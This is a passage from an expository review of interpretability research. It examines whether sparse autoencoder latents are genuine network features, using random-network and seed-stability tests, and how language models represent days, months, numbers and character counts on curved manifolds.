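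Results from chess models support this more limited conclusion. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that words may already be sparse and meaningful in the input, while a concept such as a knight fork needn't be, so a random network can't simply carry it over from the input. If so, random networks are an especially hard baseline to beat for language, where many of the concepts researchers look for are close to single words.

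### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. In the frozen-decoder design, each latent's direction is random and fixed, so the SAE can learn only when to use it. In the frozen-encoder design, the weights that trigger each latent stay random, while the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions. In the soft-frozen design, the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

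If benchmark scores reflect how well an SAE has found the network's features, a normal SAE should beat all three easily. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time.

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
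| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The paper's main claim is that SAEs with random parts match trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the scores for the random SAEs are the best from different designs. The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts but was much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder was slightly better at editing but worse at detecting concepts. The frozen decoder's random directions also came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which helped it somewhat.

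Interpretability also depended heavily on the design. Soft-frozen latents averaged 0.88 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. With a frozen encoder, chance determines what triggers each latent, and most latents were hard to describe. Only about 30 percent scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is the weakest of the three baselines because it can still learn a great deal. Let r be a latent's random starting direction. A cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 allows the new direction to be

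d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u can be any direction perpendicular to r. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in size with any given feature, since 1/√2304 is 1/48. But training can point u almost exactly at the feature, which gives d a similarity of about 0.6 with it. That is nearly thirty times what chance would give, and the encoder is free to learn exactly when the feature is present.

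Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Soft-frozen latents therefore almost certainly can't match the network's features closely, but they can still match them partly, so a tie with this baseline is compatible with a large role for learning. However, raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity with a feature to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the detection score from 0.659 to 0.637. The extra freedom at 0.8 therefore can't fully explain the baseline's scores.

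The tests also make it easy for a random dictionary to succeed. To detect a concept, researchers pick the latent that best separates examples with the concept from those without it. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit by chance. In the editing test, they copy latent strengths from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. They train a mask to select which latents to copy, so it may find a combination that works even if no single latent means "country". Distributed alignment search had a similar problem, because training on the desired effect tends to produce it.

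Another reason some of the ties mean little is that the trained and random dictionaries may have failed equally. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on editing. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

Across models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so "match" is too strong. The result is still bad for the benchmarks, because differences that should have been huge were small.

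Someone could object that SAEs represent each concept with a group of latents. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by using five latents to detect each concept instead of one. Trained SAEs beat the best random design by 3 to 8 percent. Five latents is a small group, so this doesn't settle whether larger groups matter. But they also point out that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, which makes little sense if only groups have meanings.

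Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard interpretability scores for vision models didn't correlate with one another or with a score based on written descriptions, which supports the suspicion that the scores are at fault. Blaming the scores is a fair defence of the feature-based picture, but it also removes much of the evidence that latents correspond to a network's concepts, because researchers can't dismiss high scores for random dictionaries and still rely on them for trained ones.

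### Correcting for chance matches

One statistical method for picking the best of many latents pairs each one with a fake, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the real one does, but carries no extra information about the label that researchers want to predict. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M.

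Enkhbayar trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews using all 512 latents and their knockoffs, then scored each latent by subtracting the size of its knockoff's weight from the size of its own. A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. To meet the target of at most 10 percent false discoveries, no more than 11 latents could score -0.158 or lower.

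Enkhbayar concludes that about 75 percent of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a latent for dates could fail a test about sentiment and still be a good feature. Passing the test shows that a latent carries information about sentiment, but the activations of an untrained network can too, as the earlier example of BERT with random weights shows, so passing doesn't prove that the latent is a feature. The guarantee also depends on how well a normal distribution fits the latents, and the fit is doubtful for latents that are often exactly zero.

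### Different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If SAEs find a fixed list of features, two that differ only in their seed should learn mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of such SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each.

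Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each, shared only 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One seemed to detect abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its counterpart in another SAE was only 0.10. So even an interpretable latent may not appear when the SAE is trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAEs as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

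Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of SAE dictionaries trained from different seeds with the similarity of random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction error, the usual measure of whether an SAE has finished training, could appear to have settled while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement about when latents were active improved more slowly.

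More training doesn't remove the problem, though. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the share of latents that almost never reappeared in other SAEs levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a latent pointing in a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

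The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and they tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in activity, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

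They then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The descriptions of its latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents collapsed. The SAEs were trained the same way on both networks, so whatever made the latents recur must have come largely from what GPT-2 had learned. This is some of the best evidence that SAEs do more than sort text. GPT-2 may still not use these latents, since training could also produce recurring groups of activations that later layers ignore.

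Stability alone doesn't make directions features, since principal component analysis also finds the same directions every time on the same data. The design of the SAE also has a large effect on stability. The older ReLU design had almost no unstable latents in GPT-2, with 81 percent stable, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE with a similar number of active latents. The network was the same in both cases, so at least some of the instability comes from the SAE.

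### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds may find the same structure but represent it with different latents. The three arrows from the beginning, at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, can produce any vector in that plane when added at positive strengths. They can still do so after all three are turned by 60 degrees. Each new arrow then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the nearest old ones, which is below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs that learned these two sets would therefore appear to have no latents in common, although their latents cover the same plane.

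One test of the idea used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the region covered by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for most of the variation among the unstable latents of other SAEs.

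That region is still fairly large, however, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. Two sets of directions can easily lie within the same 450 dimensions and have little else in common. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way, and concepts that lie on curves could also produce instability. If they are right, the network has reproducible structure in these regions, but the individual latents there are not features, because another set would describe the structure equally well.

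In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of an SAE's dictionary were more likely to reappear under other seeds. They had expected the opposite, which seemed reasonable because an SAE has more ways to arrange crowded latents. For SAEs on Pythia-70M, they measured how similar each latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This measure alone ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for how often a latent was active.

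A latent in a crowded region might match well only because many directions are nearby. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched latents were active. The typical correlation between a stable latent and its best match was 0.90, but it was at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the SAEs had found the same latent rather than a neighbour. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. This counts against explaining all matches by a shared subspace, but we learn little from it about the latents that fail to match. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted to explain those, so both groups may be right about different latents.

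Lim and colleagues also found that stability depends heavily on the settings. With 64 active latents, 64 percent of the dictionary was stable, compared with only 3 percent with 256. Even among the latents active often enough to measure, only about 16 percent were stable, so inactive latents alone don't explain the drop. A low figure from one SAE is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has a fixed list of features.

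### Larger dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary can change what kind of thing its latents represent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with Lewis Smith's example of three colours and three shapes. Suppose the colours and shapes are six perpendicular features of length one, and the activation vector for a blue square is blue + square.

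An SAE with six latents can learn the six parts and use two of them for each object, both at strength 1. An SAE with nine latents can learn every combination, such as (blue + square)/√2, and use just one for each object, at strength √2. Both reconstruct every object perfectly, but the strengths add up to 2 with the parts and about 1.41 with the combinations, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations. A limit on the number of active latents would too. The larger SAE ends up with latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" but none for "blue", although blue is one of the network's features.

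Objects with five properties, each with ten possible values, have 50 parts but 100,000 combinations. The extreme case is Leo Gao's dictionary with one latent for each datapoint. It would reconstruct every input perfectly with only one latent active at a time, and every latent would have a clear meaning, but the dictionary would just be a list of the inputs.

Something like this can happen with a single datapoint, even in a small dictionary. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a simple network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The network uses two neurons per number, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the transcoders normally learned the same solution. But when one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned a separate latent for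 it. The network did not process this input differently from others, and the latent was useful only because it could replace three latents with one.

Such a latent can match the network exactly on the repeated input and be wrong on nearby inputs. Suppose its strength is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds this amount to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input (1, 1, 1), the strength is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which matches the network's. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network's output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it wrongly makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

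Olah found that these latents become more likely with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty. They largely disappeared when Olah also penalized the transcoder for responding differently from the network to small changes in the input. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and doubts that a transcoder should match a real network's responses perfectly, because superposition probably blurs those responses. The example shows that a transcoder can copy a network's outputs without working in the same way.

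Leask and colleagues looked for signs of incomplete and combined latents in real SAEs. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding some of these latents usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the most similar latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other latents made the reconstruction worse until Leask and colleagues removed similar latents from the smaller SAE. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

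They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether it could break them into parts. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

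Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Their evidence for incompleteness is strong, but the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the larger SAE's directions. "Einstein" could also be a feature even if it is made of parts. A network could build the direction from "scientist" and "Germany" and then use it as a whole to look up facts about Einstein. Peng and colleagues also found matches between dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that changing the size leaves many latents intact.

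### When a description gains a word

If latents stand for the parts of a description, those active on "shovel" should mostly stay active on "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested such pairs of phrases in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the noun's latents, with larger losses for longer descriptions. In artificial data made of independent features, wide SAEs mostly behaved as expected.

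We would see this if a latent for "yellow shovel" had taken over from several latents for "shovel", as in the example of colours and shapes. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this effect, called feature absorption, is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, showed similar losses. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. On the noun itself, most of these were close to their activation threshold and not strongly suppressed, so counting latents as on or off makes some small changes look large. It may also be useful for the network to represent a shovel differently when the context gives more information about it, in which case the change occurs in the network and is not produced by the SAE.

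### What would mere clustering look like?

One way to tell parts from clusters is to leave a combination out of the SAE's training data. Suppose the data includes every combination of colour and shape except blue triangles. An SAE that has learned the six parts can reconstruct a blue triangle perfectly by adding "blue" and "triangle". If it has instead learned the eight combinations in the data, its best reconstruction with positive strengths mixes the two other blue shapes with the two other triangles. This takes four latents and leaves a third of the vector's squared length unexplained.

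The same test could count against the feature-based picture. If the network itself gave each combination a separate, perpendicular direction, any SAE trained without blue triangles would miss them completely, and a larger or better one wouldn't help. The test would be harder to run on real text, because researchers don't know the parts in advance and can't easily remove every example of a combination.

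A latent could pass this test and still play no part in what the network does, so researchers also need to compare its effects with those of random latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* makes this comparison in a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of options, a measure of how much the market expects a price to move. Five families of concepts, including interest rates and the current price, appeared in the SAEs under every seed and would count as discoveries by the usual standards. But when the researchers changed one latent at a time, only the family for "moneyness" (how far an option's strike price is from the current price) had larger effects than random latents, about 4.5 times as large.

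The results for the other four families are close to what mere clustering would produce. Their latents are stable, nameable and informative about the data, but changing them affects the forecast no more than changing random latents. One of the four, past skew, did have an effect in combination with moneyness that random pairs of latents rarely matched. Changing latents one at a time can miss such joint effects, and it can also miss a latent's role if other latents compensate for the change, so the other three families may also matter in ways the test didn't detect.

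## Are some concepts continuous curves with no switch in them?

The features discussed so far are off on most inputs and vary in strength when they are on. This doesn't suit concepts like the months. Any month a text mentions has a place in the year, and it makes little sense to ask whether that place is on or off. A network could instead store such a concept on a manifold, a smooth curve or surface in activation space along which the concept's values vary continuously.

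A curve representing the months of the year would have to be a loop, because December comes just before January. A single direction can't represent this. If January were at one end of a line and December at the other, they would be further apart than any other two months.

Finding a loop in a plot doesn't show that a network works this way. The loop may be a combination of simpler features that fit the feature-based picture, or the network may not use it.

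### Features that can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a revised version of their paper against the strictest form of the picture, define when a feature with several dimensions is a single thing. The feature gives each input on which it is active a list of numbers. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides the list into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

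- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- Mixture: the inputs form two groups that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. This happens if each breed of dog has its own direction, because a text about poodles then has a strength of zero for every other breed.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 are an example. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line crosses it at no more than two points.

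Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. Their separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part gives about the other under any rotation. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. If the seven weekdays are the corners of a regular heptagon, a thin band can contain at most two of them, or 29 percent. If each day instead has its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven days, or 86 percent, have zero strength along any one of those directions.

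To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and ran both tests on two-dimensional projections of the results. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30. Each group's projection showed the values in order around a circle.

A mixture can look irreducible under this method because the method tests projections. For example, a mixture of seven perpendicular directions of equal length gives seven equidistant points, which also form a regular heptagon when projected onto a suitable plane. But the days would probably be in the wrong order. Ignoring the starting point and direction of travel, seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve months in almost 20 million. The search used no labels, so the calendar order must have come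 from the activations.

Order isn't enough, because GPT-2 has the circles for days and months but can't do the calculation. When Engels and colleagues tested it on questions such as which day is two days from Monday, it got 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 right for months. Random guesses would get about 7 and 12.

### Moving a day around the circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do better, answering about 30 of 49 weekday questions and at least 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find a circle in these models' activations for the starting day or month. They then moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire vector from a question about the other day. If each day had its own perpendicular direction,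 a single plane would contain only part of the difference between days, so the intervention should have worked less well.

In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, where no day lies. The model's answer depended mainly on the position's angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, which suggests that it can represent times between the named days.

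These experiments show that the models use the circle to identify the day or month in the question, but not that they find the answer by moving around the circle.

### Numbers on a helix

Number circles offer a way to do the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers below 100. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as

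h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), …],

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine quantities in activation space. A line and one circle together form a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, since each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which represents 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with period 2 represents whether a number is odd or even. The circle with period 100 gives a rough idea of the number's size, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the circles with shorter periods help tell them apart.

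Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching its prediction for one number into a problem that contained a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, while patching in the real activation vector raised it by 8.34. Nine principal components of the real vector gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the number of parameters alone can't explain the result.

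The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that components in the middle layers take in the helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines two angles into their sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions using its ordinary number circles rather than a circle with period 12 for months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

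They showed this by patching between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model usually answered 14 or, oddly, 114, and never a month. Calendar questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months often gave February. They found where to patch with distributed alignment search, which can exaggerate effects, but they trained it on each task separately, so it could not have been fitted to these exchanges between tasks.

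The timing also counts against a calculation on the month circle. Llama combines its two inputs at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found number circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle for the resulting month didn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the month in the question therefore seems to supply an input, and the circle near the output seems to represent the answer, so inferring the algorithm from either one would have led to the wrong algorithm.

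Even the number circles may not be the whole mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to increase the circles' radius tenfold to change the model's answer by steering along them, which suggests that later layers also used something else.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives the most complete account of a model computing with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, find the current line's length in characters, and work out whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens instead of letters, so it can't count the characters directly.

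When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 percent of their variation in six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count from an early layer, explaining 98.5 percent of its variance. A probe can do well on such a curve if position along one direction rises steadily with the count, as height does along a spiral staircase. The probe's success therefore need not mean that the count has a direction of its own, as the feature-based picture might suggest.

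The extra dimensions make it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors through products of their entries. If the count c and the width w each had only one direction, the comparison would contain a multiple of c × w, which keeps growing with c and has no peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that both are angles, θ_c and θ_w, on a circle. A head can rotate the first by a fixed angle δ and take the dot product, which gives

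cos(θ_c + δ − θ_w).

This is highest when the count is slightly below the width, whatever the width is. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose weights rotate the real curves in this way. Several heads use different rotations, and their combined output indicates how many characters are left. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left.

Removing the six dimensions from one early layer made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. In one example where the current line had 42 characters, replacing the average activations for 42 with those for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to do this.

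Gurnee and colleagues also used what they knew about the heads to interfere with the count. Some of these heads treat "@@" as a starting point because it marks one in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

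Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence than the weekday experiments because they found the weights that rotate the curve, as well as showing that changing the curve affects the output. But the curve isn't the only possible description, since ten sparse latents together also cover it.

Other models may count in a similar way. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the character count as a helix. Removing the three dimensions that contained the helix sharply increased line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* covers several open models and reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

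### The arc and the chord

If a concept lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values should leave the curve. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, Tuesday and Friday are three steps apart, or about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(77°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, while a path along the arc stays at radius 1.

Comparing the straight path with the arc tests this. If weekdays were positions along a single direction, the middle of the straight path would be an ordinary value between Wednesday and Thursday. If they lie on a curve, the straight path should give outputs the model doesn't normally produce, while the arc should pass through Wednesday and Thursday.

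Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with weekdays, months, letters and ages. They drew a smooth curve through the average activation vector for each value and compared steering along it with steering in a straight line. Steering along the curve moved probability steadily from one value to the next. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between values that weren't neighbours, and near the middle of the path an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any of the values.

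They also measured how far the outputs were from those the model gives without intervention. The distance for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar result for a model's predictions of normally distributed numbers. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 made the predictions far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the curve kept their spread close to normal.

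These results count against a single line, but they are weaker evidence against a separate feature for each day. Wurgaft and colleagues drew their curve through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect the model to answer "Wednesday" and "Thursday" at those points even if each day had its own direction. Separate directions would also make the midpoint of the straight path a mixture of "Tuesday" and "Friday", so the probability would jump from one to the other along that path.

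On a flat circle, however, the middle of the straight path is close to the centre but still points between Wednesday and Thursday. Its dot product with each of those days is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for Tuesday and Friday. If later layers read the days with dot products, Wednesday and Thursday should still be the most likely answers, though by a smaller margin than on the arc.

A curve can also produce the jump if it bends through more dimensions. Suppose we add a second circle, on which the days go around twice as fast, so that each day is at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). At the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, the dot products are then −0.36 for Wednesday and Thursday and 0.86 for Tuesday and Friday. A third circle, with 3θ, would put all seven days at the same distance from one another, just as seven separate directions would. With only seven values, the difference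 between a curve and separate directions is therefore a matter of degree.

Another of Wurgaft and colleagues' results has the same problem. They found that distances along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly with distances along a similar curve through the outputs, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. But if neighbouring values are about equally far apart in both spaces, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of steps between values, and separate directions would give the same correlation.

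A stricter test would leave out some values when fitting the curve. For example, researchers could omit ages 40 to 50, steer the model along the curve through the gap, and see whether it gives the missing ages in order. If each age had its own unrelated direction, there would be no reason to expect the curve fitted to the other ages to pass near the missing ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark did part of this with their helix, and the numbers they left out of the fit still fell in the expected places.

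### Why curves form

The statistics of language may be enough to produce these shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are sine and cosine waves, and plotting a sine against the matching cosine gives a circle.

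Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry determines the geometry of word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words around it. Their predictions also matched large language models. In embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions, the shape persisted even after they removed every sentence that named two months together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words appear with each month.

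This makes circles less surprising, but also weaker evidence about computation. A word embedding can have a circle of months without doing calendar arithmetic. As with the sparse latents in random networks, the shape may reflect the text more than what the network does with it.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain what distances along such a curve might mean. They assume that each value of a concept has its own direction, that these directions change continuously, and that the cosine similarity between two nearby values is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values.

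For two arrows u and v of length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2·(cosine similarity). When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so

‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

Each small step in the concept therefore has a proportional length on the curve, and adding up the steps gives the same proportion for longer paths. For example, ten years would cover the same length anywhere on a curve of years. The proportion doesn't hold for straight-line distances between distant points, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

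Modell and colleagues checked this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The rank correlation between a year and its position along the curve was over 0.99. They also plotted the weekday and month circles from Mistral in three dimensions, where the circles weave up and down, which the usual flat plot hides. This fits the arc-and-chord results, which a flat circle couldn't fully explain.

### How plots and prompts can create curves

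Projection can add structure as well as hide it. Gurnee and colleagues started with artificial vectors arranged in a smooth loop, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. When they projected these onto five dimensions, the loop developed ripples much like those in Claude's counting curve. Ripples can therefore appear whenever many ordered values have to fit into a few dimensions, and their presence alone doesn't show that a network uses them.

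A probe can also find a circle that isn't there. If the representations of the seven days are all equally far apart, they have no order, and their differences span six dimensions. A linear probe that uses five of these dimensions, chosen at random, can on average reproduce five sixths of the variation in a perfect circle, with the days in any order the researcher chooses. For twelve months, the figure is only five elevenths. Engels and colleagues' probe also used five dimensions, so the weekday circles it found need support from their interventions and unsupervised search. Still, this approach doesn't always find a circle, and Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably use it to find the answer's circle at layer 18.

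Prompts also produce misleading curves. Most of these studies use templates, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", in which little changes except the concept. Nearly all the variation in the activations then comes from that concept, so it will dominate a plot even if it makes up only a small part of the activations on ordinary text. Averaging over prompts with the same answer removes more of the other variation. Engels and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Hanna and co-workers found numbers arranged in a U shape in GPT-2. The shape had no causal effect, and Hanna and co-workers had shown it for only one kind of prompt.

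Small changes in wording can also affect the results. *Curved Inference* (2025) warns that the phrasing of supposedly neutral prompts may increase the measured curvature, though it measures how activations bend from layer to layer rather than the shape of a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also collects its curves with templates, but uses steering to check whether they affect the output. The line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. They inserted the line breaks artificially, but the text was varied prose, and fixed-width text is common in training data.

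Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that templates made their concepts easy to isolate, and that concepts such as refusal or sycophancy may not have a similar shape. Nobody knows in advance what order the values of sycophancy should have, so it would be much harder to tell a real curve from one the method created.

### Training a model towards a curve

If a model computes with a curve, making the curve more regular might improve its answers. Todd and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. Without rewarding correct answers, they trained the model to move its activations towards ideal circles for numbers in calendar questions, or towards an ideal helix for the character count.

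Training on these representations raised accuracy on calendar questions with offsets of up to 95 months from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, slightly above the 71.9 percent from ordinary training on the answers. It also reduced the average line-break error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, though ordinary training reduced it further, to 4.6. These improvements support the earlier evidence that the representations matter, since training on irrelevant ones would probably not have helped so much.

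But training towards the curve seems to have improved the answers mostly by changing something other than the curve. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, and copying a random subspace of the same size had the same negligible effect. For the helix, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. In the calendar task, copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

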